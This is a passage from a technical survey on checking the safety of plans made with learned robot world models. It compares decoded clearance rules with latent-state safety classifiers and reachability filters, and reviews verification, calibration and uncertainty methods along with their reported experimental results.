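$K$ and $S$ depend only on the networks, so an engineer can bound them without running the robot. Testing many pairs of nearby latents can miss the steepest point, which may lie between the samples. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, the preprint on planning with a learned safety constraint, enforces a bound on the dynamics model during training. After every update, its method shrinks any weight matrix that stretches its input by more than a set factor. The product of these factors bounds the sensitivity of the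 whole network, and was 1.2 or 1.5 in the experiments.

Even these limits allow large errors over a plan of 10 to 30 steps. Over 10 steps, the one-step error can grow 26-fold at a limit of 1.2 and 113-fold at 1.5. The preprint uses the limits to control the error from replacing the network with a straight-line approximation while the planner improves a plan, not to bound the model's error about the real world.

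The one-step error $n$ is harder to bound because it compares the model with the real system. More test drives can reveal a larger error, but they can't rule out a larger error in an untested situation unless the real system changes smoothly between the tested ones. Contact often breaks this assumption. A robot 1 mm from a box and a robot touching it are in almost the same state, but the next push moves the box only if the robot is touching it.

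When the check runs an object detector on decoded images, the proof must also limit how much the detector's output can change when the image changes slightly. Many detectors report an object only if their confidence exceeds a threshold, so a tiny change in the image can make the object disappear from the output. The measured distance then jumps, for example, from 0.4 m to no obstacle, and no finite sensitivity bound covers such a jump.

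### Bounding a network that reads images

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) showed how to bound the output of a network that takes images as input, for a much smaller problem. The controller steers a simulated aircraft along a runway. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error from an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image taken by a camera on the wing, and a fixed formula turns these estimates into a steering angle.

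They trained a generator, a network that draws the runway picture for a given position and heading. Two further inputs account for details such as where the painted dashes fall in the frame. They then joined the generator to the controller, which gave one network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. The proof has three steps:

1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, use a verification program to find the smallest and largest steering angle that the joined network can output.
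3. Use the aircraft's equations of motion to find every cell it could reach next, and repeat.

The proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, provided the heading error is reasonably small. If the initial heading is within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, the aircraft also settles near the centre line within 16 seconds.

This guarantee covers only the pictures the generator can produce, and it takes the equations of motion as given. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how far each of their 10,000 training pictures was from the nearest picture the generator could draw. One version of the generator drew almost nothing but the gaps between the painted dashes. A proof using that version would have been just as formal but would not have covered much of the runway. All the training pictures came from one 200 m stretch of a single runway in a flight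 simulator, so the guarantee doesn't extend to other runways or weather.

An engineer could join a world model's decoder to a distance-measuring network in the same way and bound the measured distance over a region of latent states. The obstacle is the number of inputs. LeWorldModel's latent has 192 numbers, and splitting each into just two intervals gives about $6 \times 10^{57}$ cells. The result would also bound only the distance measured in decoded pictures, so the errors of the dynamics model and the encoder would still need separate bounds.

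### Proofs that go through the encoder

Other researchers leave the decoder out of the proof. They prove that a region of latent space is safe and then extend the result to every real state that the encoder maps into that region.

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, start from a worst-case version of the one-step error:

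$$\sup_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \|E(f(x)) - f_z(E(x))\| \le \gamma.$$

Here $E$ is the encoder, $f$ is the real system under a chosen controller, and $f_z$ is the latent dynamics under the same controller. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of real states the proof covers. The condition is Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's first requirement for a faithful model, relaxed to allow an error of up to $\gamma$.

Their second requirement, that different states never share a latent, isn't needed here because Lutkus and colleagues count a latent as safe only if no unsafe state maps to it. In the earlier shadow example, the latent shared by the boxes at 0.2 m and 0.4 m counts as unsafe. This rule is cautious, and with a poor encoder very little of the latent space may count as safe.

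The proof then uses a barrier function $h$, a number that is zero or more throughout the protected region. The controller must prevent it from falling too fast, so that in the model $h$ keeps at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of its value at each step. If $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of latent state, the real system satisfies

$$h(E(x_{t+1})) \ge (1 - \alpha)\,h(E(x_t)) - L\gamma.$$

Once $h$ is above $-L\gamma/\alpha$, it can't fall below that value, so an engineer who leaves that much room between the protected region and the true danger has a guarantee with no time limit. The error doesn't accumulate as it does in a rollout, because the controller encodes the real state again at every step. The factor $1-\alpha$, which is below 1, replaces $K$.

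Their collision example has two simulated cars that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. One drives straight ahead at constant speed while the other steers around it, and an unmodelled disturbance changes the second car's motion by up to 1 unit per second. With $\alpha = 2$, the theory requires an extra $1/2$ unit, so the controller aims for 5. The simulated disturbance always pushed the cars toward each other, and they still stayed at least 4.5 units apart. The example uses a hand-written encoder, which outputs the relative position and one heading, and assumes the limit on the disturbance in advance.

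In Lutkus and colleagues' cart-pole example, the encoder is a trained network that compresses four numbers into two. The example concerns whether the pole settles, not collisions, but it shows how loose such bounds can be. The general formula gave an error region of size 3.13, whereas evaluating the error directly gave 1.93. The researchers computed these worst-case values on a grid of points, which they say doesn't rigorously verify the system. They leave camera images and planners that optimise over a horizon to future work. They also note that the decoder plays no direct role in their stability result and only helps to train the encoder.

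Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, treat merged states differently by predicting a set of next latents, because a latent shared by several real states can have several successors. They divide the latent space into cells and use a Gaussian process, a regression method that also estimates its own uncertainty, to find every cell that could follow each one. A standard model-checking program then looks for cells from which every possible path reaches the goal without entering an unsafe cell. If a cell passes, the same holds for every real state in the domain that the encoder maps into it, with at least 99.99% confidence.

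The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The system has no noise, its state is fully observable, and its controller is fixed in advance.
- Independent samples of real transitions are available, and there are enough of them to train an accurate predictor.
- The engineer knows a limit on how sharply the real dynamics can change, and which states are reachable in one step.
- The encoder is a convex function of its input, with further restrictions on its layers.

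Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the convexity restriction limits what the latent space can express. They train a decoder and a simple dynamics network along with the encoder, but write that the decoder and dynamics network "hold no guarantees on correctness", so the proof doesn't use them.

Their largest test is a simulated robot that drives around obstacles using 24 distance readings. The encoder compresses its 26-number state to two numbers. The method verified about 48% of the latent space by area, and building the map of transitions took an average of 1.7 hours. In one cell near an obstacle, one run ended safely and another did not, so the only correct verdict for that cell is "undecided". The controller is a single trained network, so the proof covers one closed loop and would not cover a planner that compares thousands of action sequences.

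### Calibrated errors and plans chosen by search

Worst-case limits are so demanding that many researchers settle for limits that hold with a chosen probability. An engineer could calibrate the decoded position without estimating $n$, $K$ or $S$. The robot carries out 99 plans, and the engineer measures the distance between its decoded and true positions at step 5 each time. The 95th smallest of these 99 errors becomes the limit. If this is 0.08 m, the error of a new plan drawn in the same way stays within 0.08 m with a probability of at least 95%. The plan with a margin of 0.1 m now passes, although the worst-case rule rejected it.

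The guarantee holds only for plans drawn in the same way as the calibration data, and a planner doesn't draw its plans that way. LeWorldModel's planner can examine 9,000 action sequences for one plan. Suppose the decoding error exceeds the calibrated limit in 5% of them, or 450. If the errors are unrelated to the cost, the chosen plan is still within the limit 95% of the time. But an error that places the robot too close to its goal also lowers the cost, which makes the planner more likely to choose that sequence. If the lowest-cost sequence is always among the 450, every plan the robot carries out exceeds the limit, even though the calibration was done correctly.

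The safety check also selects plans. Among plans that would really end too close to the box, it passes only those whose errors make the clearance look larger than it is.

A stricter limit could in theory cover all candidates at once, but splitting a 5% failure rate among 9,000 sequences requires at least 179,999 calibration plans run on the real robot. Even that many would not be enough, because after the first round the cross-entropy method draws its sequences from a distribution shaped by the model's scores, so they no longer resemble the calibration plans.

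Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, reduce the problem by calibrating the steps that the robot actually takes. Their system plans from camera images with a world model similar to LeWorldModel. Its latent state also includes the change since the previous frame, so it contains information about speed. The method works as follows:

1. Run the dynamics model on held-out transitions and measure its one-step errors. A trained network estimates the shape of the error for each state and action, and the calibration sets its size.
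2. Plan a path in latent space together with a feedback controller that corrects deviations from it.
3. Propagate the error sets along the path, which gives a tube around it that should contain the real latents.
4. Require a trained safety classifier to accept the whole tube. Its threshold is set so that only a small, chosen share of unsafe calibration images would pass.
5. Keep the tube inside an ellipsoid that contains most of the calibration latents.

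If the horizon has $T$ steps and the allowed failure probability is $\delta$, each step gets $\delta/T$. Nath and colleagues prove that the real latents then stay inside the tube for the whole horizon with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$ and 15 steps, the calibration needs at least 299 transitions, which are easy to collect.

The theorem is about the real system as the encoder represents it, since each latent in it comes from a real image. Whether those latents correspond to safe situations depends on the classifier, which has its own calibration and chance of error. The theorem also assumes that the controller handles a linear approximation of the dynamics model around the plan, and the proof has no separate term for the approximation error.

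The assumption most vulnerable to the planner's search is that execution errors are exchangeable with calibration errors, meaning that shuffling the two sets together wouldn't change any probabilities. Nath and colleagues state this assumption and support it by collecting calibration data from varied starting points and goals. They also use the ellipsoid to keep plans near that data.

The ellipsoid limits latent states but not actions, and a latent close to real data can still be wrong, as Tian and colleagues showed with adversarial plans on Wall. That model looked normal on held-out data, so calibrating on the same kind of recordings could also have missed its fault. Calibrating on the planner's own runs would come closer to meeting the assumption, but a new limit changes which plans the planner picks, so the engineer would then have to recheck the calibration.

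The test results are encouraging. The table gives the share of simulated runs that followed the safety rule, from about 35 starts and goals per task. The middle column is for the same kind of planner with the classifier and the ellipsoid but no tubes.

| Task and rule | With error tubes | Without error tubes | No safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm, limit on one joint angle | 100% | 100% | 0% |
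| Moving a cube, gripper below 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Two arms moving a rope around an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 54% |

On the cube task, allowing for the model's errors mattered far more than having a safety rule. A planner that ignored those errors broke the height limit in about two-thirds of its runs, even though its classifier had accepted the predicted paths. With no violations in 35 runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as 8%. Nath and colleagues also tested the rope task on real robot arms, but without the planner's safety parts. These results come from one preprint.

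An engineer could replace the classifier with a decoder and the clearance rule. The tube would then become a range of decoded distances, and the check would apply to the smallest one. The engineer would also need to calibrate the decoder's error, especially on unsafe states, where a mistake causes a crash.

### Plans that are certified only in the model

The successive convexification preprint labels a plan "certified" when it meets the safety constraint at every step in the learned model and no small change would improve it. The first condition is a passed check, and the second concerns the plan's quality. Neither requires comparing the model with the real environment.

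The safety constraint in these tests is close to the rule for the warehouse robot. A small network estimates the distance to the nearest hazard in metres from the latent state, which makes it a decoder with a single output. The planner subtracts a buffer $\epsilon$ and limits how quickly the remaining margin may shrink. The buffer plays the same role as the spare clearance $Le$, except that the preprint tries several values instead of deriving one. Training the network requires distance measurements, which the preprint assumes are part of every observation.

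The simulated robot drives to a series of goals among hazards, and an episode ends at the first violation. The table shows two buffers for each of the two tasks, with 30 episodes per setting.

| Task | Buffer | Steps with a certified plan | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hazards | none | 97% | 57% |
| 8 hazards | 0.5 m | 58% | 7% |
| 10 hazards and 10 vases | none | 81% | 37% |
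| 10 hazards and 10 vases | 0.5 m | 61% | 43% |

The planner certified the most plans when it had no buffer, but in that setting the robot hit something in more than half of the episodes on the easier task. A high share of certified plans is therefore not evidence of real safety. Without a buffer, a plan may pass along the edge of a hazard, where even a small error in the predicted distance causes a violation.

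On the more crowded task, a buffer of 0.1 or 0.2 m lowered the violation rate to 13%, but 0.5 m raised it again. With the 0.5 m buffer, the planner chose a plan that still broke the constraint in 26% of steps, compared with none when it had no buffer. This is the 20-step problem from the box example in practice. If the required clearance is too large, the planner can't find a plan that passes the check, but it still has to act.

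Pooled over both tasks and the buffers from 0.1 to 0.5 m, 21% of episodes ended in a violation, compared with 25% for each of two sampling planners with the same computing time. The difference is too small to be reliable.

A passed check was still informative in these tests. With a buffer of at least 0.1 m, a violation followed within the planning horizon after 0.04% of steps whose plan met the constraint and 3% of steps whose plan didn't. The gap was the same for the two sampling planners, although they examined about 390,000 action sequences at every step. If heavy search always found plans that only looked safe, their gap should have been much smaller.

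That is some evidence that selection by the planner doesn't always invalidate a check, but the conditions were favourable. The robot had only two controls, the observations were distance readings instead of camera images, and the training data included many violations. The preprint also warns that optimisers select inputs where a learned model wrongly predicts complete safety, and that offline data can't correct those predictions.

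## When is it better to check the latent state directly?

Checking the latent state directly makes most sense when the hazard can't be expressed as a distance, or when there isn't time to decode every candidate plan. The check is a classifier trained on latent states from recordings in which people have labeled the failures. It avoids decoder errors, but it requires recorded failures and an encoder that preserves the information that makes a situation recognizable as dangerous.

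### From a failure classifier to a safety filter

The latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues starts with a small network that gives each latent state $z$ a margin $\ell(z)$. The training loss is $\max(0, \delta - \ell)$ for a safe observation and $\max(0, \delta + \ell)$ for a failure, where $\delta$ is a small positive constant. Training therefore pushes the margins of safe states to at least $\delta$ and those of failures to at most $-\delta$. The sign of the margin classifies a state as safe or a failure, but its size isn't a distance in any unit.

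This classifier recognises a spill only once the sweets are on the table. To act earlier, the filter uses reachability analysis, a method from control theory that finds the states from which no action can prevent a failure. It computes a value

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(\hat z')\Big\},$$

where $\hat z'$ is the latent state that the dynamics model predicts after action $a$. $V(z)$ is the worst margin on the way if the robot does its best to stay safe from now on. If it is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does.

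The two warehouse robots are both 0.4 m from the box, one moving at 0.2 m/s and the other at 1.2 m/s. If, for simplicity, $\ell$ is the margin in metres, both have $\ell = 0.1$. The slow robot can stop 0.38 m from the box, so its value is 0.08. The fast one hits the box even under full braking, so its clearance falls to zero and its value is −0.3. The equation reproduces the braking rule without anyone specifying a stopping distance, provided that the latent state contains the speed and the dynamics model predicts braking correctly.

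Nobody can solve this equation exactly for a latent state of several hundred numbers. Nakamura and colleagues instead train a network to approximate $V$ by reinforcement learning, using only imagined rollouts. In their vehicle test, each rollout starts from the encoding of a recorded frame and stops after 25 steps, before it drifts too far from the training data. They discount the future slightly so that the training converges to a single answer. The same training produces a backup policy that picks the action with the highest value.

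At run time, the dynamics model predicts the next state from the action that the robot's ordinary controller proposes. If the value of that state is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. The thresholds, 0.4 in the simulated manipulation task and 0.3 on a real arm, leave some room for numerical errors and delays.

### How well the filters work

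In the vehicle test, a simulated car drives at a constant 1 m/s and must avoid a round obstacle by steering alone. The test is useful because the exact answer is known. Compared with the exact solution, the latent filter called about 1.4% of the unsafe states safe and 2.7% of the safe states unsafe. A filter trained in the same way on the car's true position and heading called more unsafe states safe (5.0%) but fewer safe states unsafe (1.0%). Of 250 starting points where the exact solution succeeds, the latent filter's backup policy kept the car safe in 240. These results are good, but the conditions were easy because the world model had learned from 2,000 trajectories of random driving around one obstacle.

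In a harder simulation, a robot arm lifts a green block from between two red ones. It may touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a collision test would be the wrong rule. In one replayed sequence, the classifier flagged only the final frame, at step 28, when the red blocks were lying flat, but the value had already turned negative at step 14, as they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter lowered the share with a toppled block from 36% (18 runs) to 20% (10 runs) and raised successful lifts from 64% to 80%. With so few failures, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

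Nakamura and colleagues then tested a real arm on the open bag of sweets. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed a spill. A controller that had learned to lift the bag from the wrong end spilled in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter it spilled in four, and in three of those only a single sweet fell out. The filter also worked on bags of a different colour from those in training, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. They attribute this to the encoder treating the bags as similar, while the dynamics model has never learned how a stiffer bag moves.

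### The two approaches on the same terms

| | Hand-written rule on decoded output | Classifier on latent states |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Positions, occupied cells or object outlines | Situations marked safe or failed |
| Reading the rule | Anyone can read "at least 0.3 m" | The rule is a set of network weights, so people can only test it on examples |
| Changing the rule after training | Edit a number | Retrain the classifier and the value function |
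| Spilling and toppling | Needs a formula and a decoder that outputs the right quantities | Needs people who can recognise the failure in a picture |
| Computing cost while planning | Decode each step of each plan and, for images, run a detector | Run a small network on each predicted latent |
| Decoder errors | Fully exposed | Not exposed |

The labels differ mainly in what they record. Someone can quickly mark a frame as "spilled", but nobody can record the position of every sweet in a closed bag. Both approaches still need a world model trained on unsafe data, and Nakamura and colleagues state that their filter can only protect against outcomes that the world model can predict.

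Toppling is a weaker argument for the latent approach than spilling, which has no comparable geometric rule. Nakamura and colleagues used angles from the simulator to label a red block as fallen when it was within 1 radian of lying flat. An engineer with a decoder that outputs block angles could apply that rule directly.

Skipping the decoder does not guarantee fewer mistakes. In tests by Mao and colleagues, latent classifiers missed fewer hazards than image classifiers on distorted images but missed more on real images.

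### Planning without pictures

The clearest evidence on compute comes from *Hydra*, an August 2026 preprint by Nazeri, Card and colleagues. It presents a navigation model that scores candidate paths without decoding any images. The model predicts a vector and replaces it with the nearest entry in a codebook, which is a learned list of vectors. The codebooks have 2,048 entries for images, 64 for movements and 64 for motor commands. The planner searches over sequences of entries and decodes only the best-scoring path into commands.

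Hydra's score for a path combines the distance to the goal with a penalty for departing from collision-free human driving and with two warning signals:

- The quantisation error is the distance between the predicted image vector and the nearest codebook entry. It is large when the model predicts something unlike its training data.
- The predictive entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many image entries, so it is unsure what comes next.

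Hydra planned in about 0.9 seconds, using three rounds of 18 candidates and 12 steps each. Navigation World Model (NWM), which generates an image for each step and compares it with a picture of the goal, took over 500 seconds with the same settings. In ten runs per scenario, Hydra reached the goal ten times without obstacles, eight times with an obstacle in the way and eight times around a blind corner, while NWM never reached it.

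The 500-fold gap doesn't apply to decoded checks in general. The budget amounts to 648 images, and NWM needs 250 network passes for each, so most of the time probably goes into generating images with a diffusion model. A small post-hoc decoder or a single shared forecast like RiskWorld's would take far less compute. Fast planning also doesn't guarantee safety. VertiFormer, an older model from the same group that also scores paths without images, planned in 0.7 seconds but failed every run with an obstacle.

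Nazeri and colleagues tested the warning signals by having Hydra predict what would happen if the robot drove straight into an obstruction. Both signals rose as the path approached it. The model then replaced the obstruction with open pavement, and both signals dropped, because invented pavement resembles the training data as closely as real pavement does. A clearance test on the decoded frames after that point would have passed, and so would a latent check that looked only at the end of the plan. An engineer should therefore use the highest warning value along the whole path.

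This is one plotted rollout, and the signals also rose in front of foliage that the robot could safely drive past. Nazeri and colleagues add that a flat wall is easy to encode and may raise little warning, which is a problem in a warehouse full of plain boxes. Pedestrians also tend to disappear from Hydra's predictions, which they attribute to the limited size of the image codebook.

The signals still helped on average. Removing any one of the entropy term, the quantisation term or the penalty for unusual driving raised collisions from 0.2 per run to between 0.4 and 0.8, on both a four-legged and a wheeled robot. Each setting had only ten runs, so the ranking of the three terms is unreliable. The planner also weighs these terms against reaching the goal, rather than treating them as limits that a plan must satisfy.

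### Hazards that the camera doesn't show

A latent check can't detect a hazard that the robot's sensors don't reveal. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, with a limit of 72°C. A filter that used only a colour camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. A filter that also used a thermal camera lifted it every time.

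They also measured the fraction of the uncertainty about safety that each kind of image removes. This is $I(Y;X)/H(Y)$, the information that the observation $X$ provides about the safety label $Y$, divided by the total uncertainty in $Y$. It was 0.22 for colour images and 0.80 for thermal ones. A simple classifier on the colour images was still right 87% of the time because most frames were safe, but its accuracy fell to 63% when safe and unsafe frames counted equally.

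Decoding the latent state into a colour picture wouldn't help, since the picture doesn't show the temperature either. Training the world model to reconstruct thermal images from colour input did help. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the colour camera, though often much earlier than necessary. The same training would help a decoded check too. The training labels came from a written rule, that the wax region in the thermal image has an average brightness above 0.75, and an engineer could apply that rule to the decoded thermal image. The check would be no more accurate than the model's guess at the temperature.

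A second experiment used an opaque bottle that might hold rice or be empty. The camera shows a spill once it happens, but not whether the bottle contains rice. For more than half of the action sequences that ended in a spill, the colour-only model gave a failure probability below 20%. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the model gave a probability that low for only one such sequence.

Kim and colleagues fixed this by calibrating the threshold on 50 recorded spills, aiming to let about 12% of spills through. Each version then spilled in 7 of 50 runs with a full bottle. But to limit misses without touch information, the colour-only filter blocked 82% of the harmless pours from an empty bottle, compared with 40% for the version with touch.

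### How much a latent state forces a filter to refuse

In the November 2026 preprint *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian note that a proof about the latent state doesn't automatically cover the real system. It needs a margin for real states that share a latent, in addition to the margin for model error that Lutkus and colleagues require. In the earlier shadow example, where boxes at 0.2 m and 0.4 m share a latent, a certificate computed for the 0.4 m case needs a 0.2 m margin to cover the 0.2 m case too. Calculating that margin requires the true states, which recorded data usually lacks.

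Their alternative needs only recorded actions labelled safe or hazardous. They sort the latents into 100 clusters and the actions into nine groups, and call each combination a cell. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe records and $b_j$ hazardous ones, the overlap is

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j},$$

the share of safe records whose cell also contains a hazard. A filter that gives one verdict per cell can reject every recorded hazard only by refusing at least this share of the safe actions. The overlap depends on the number of cells, so it can compare encoders only at the same resolution.

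They tested three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal past a randomly placed block. The ball's position and speed come from its own sensors, but the block appears only in the camera images. They calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of hazards. The planner used the same world model throughout.

| Input to the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Goals reached |
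|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent of the unchanged world model | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Latent of a world model also trained on safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Latent of a separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of its episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. With the separate encoder, 6% ended against a wall and 1% against the block.

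The unchanged world model's filter met its 2% limit overall but accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. The limit applies to the average hazard, so a filter can satisfy it by catching the walls and missing most hazards that are new to the scene. Mootz and colleagues confirmed the cause with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The latents for the two scenes in each pair were almost identical, and the filter never distinguished between them.

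A decoder attached to that latent state would have the same problem, so the choice between a latent classifier and a decoded rule matters little here. A second encoder that reads the camera image helps in both cases.

The experiment covers one maze and one world model, and the calibration hazards came from random actions, not from the planner. The refusal rates also depend on the classifier. The same small network refused 26% of safe actions when given the full true state, more than it refused when given the separate encoder's latent.

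### Using both checks

An engineer could run a latent check inside the planning loop and apply the clearance rule to decoded pictures as an audit. LeWorldModel's planner can try 9,000 action sequences of five predicted latents each, so decoding everything would mean producing 45,000 pictures for one plan. If a latent classifier screens the candidates, only the winning plan's five latents need decoding. A person can then read and challenge the clearance rule's result, and cases where the two checks disagree are worth adding to the training data.

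If the audit fails, the robot should brake, because asking the planner for new plans until one passes would make the audit part of the search. The audit uses the same predicted latents as the classifier, so it can expose a bad classifier but not a dynamics model that wrongly predicts a safe stop. Giving one check separate access to the camera image, as in Mootz and colleagues' third design, reduces this shared weakness.

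Wrong predictions need a different safeguard. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose world model was trained without examples of the car entering a danger zone. When the car enters the zone, the model predicts that it will jump to a safe place. An ordinary latent filter trained on such predictions learns to treat the zone as harmless.

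Their filter, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures their disagreement $u$, separating it from ordinary randomness in the environment. The margin becomes

$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

with $\kappa$ a positive constant and $\epsilon$ a calibrated threshold. Too much disagreement therefore counts as a failure, and the backup policy learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers. Nath and colleagues' ellipsoid, which keeps plans near the calibration data, serves a similar purpose.

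In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block out of a stack, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. The share of unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%. A separate car test, with no failures in the training data, showed why the measure has to include the action. A filter that scored the novelty of the latent state alone recognised only 56% of the unsafe states. Including the action raised this to 87%, and the disagreement measure reached 95%.

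The calibration behind $\epsilon$ limits how often familiar transitions trigger the alarm, but not how many dangerous ones go unnoticed. Seo and colleagues point out that a prediction can be wrong even in familiar situations.

The other weakness of a latent classifier is that changing the rule means retraining it. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) partly solves this by letting the user specify what to avoid with a picture. The system encodes the picture, compares it with the robot's latent state and counts the state as a failure if the two are similar enough. During training, the value function receives randomly chosen recorded images as the thing to avoid, so it can handle a new picture without further training. Agrawal and colleagues report that in tests with a simulated car and a real arm sweeping objects across a table, the adaptable filter did about as well as one trained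 for a single rule.

Similarity to an example image is a less precise rule than a distance. A photograph of the robot too close to a box also shows the floor, the lighting and the shelves, and raw similarity between latents often didn't match what people meant by a failure. The method therefore uses an extra network, trained on labelled data, to pick out the relevant features. The similarity threshold is calibrated on pairs of images that people have labelled as alike, and it can be changed later without retraining. A warehouse manager who wants 0.5 m of clearance instead of 0.3 m would still have to supply a new picture or recalibrate the threshold. The calibration also covers only the similarity score, not the learned value function that triggers the backup policy.
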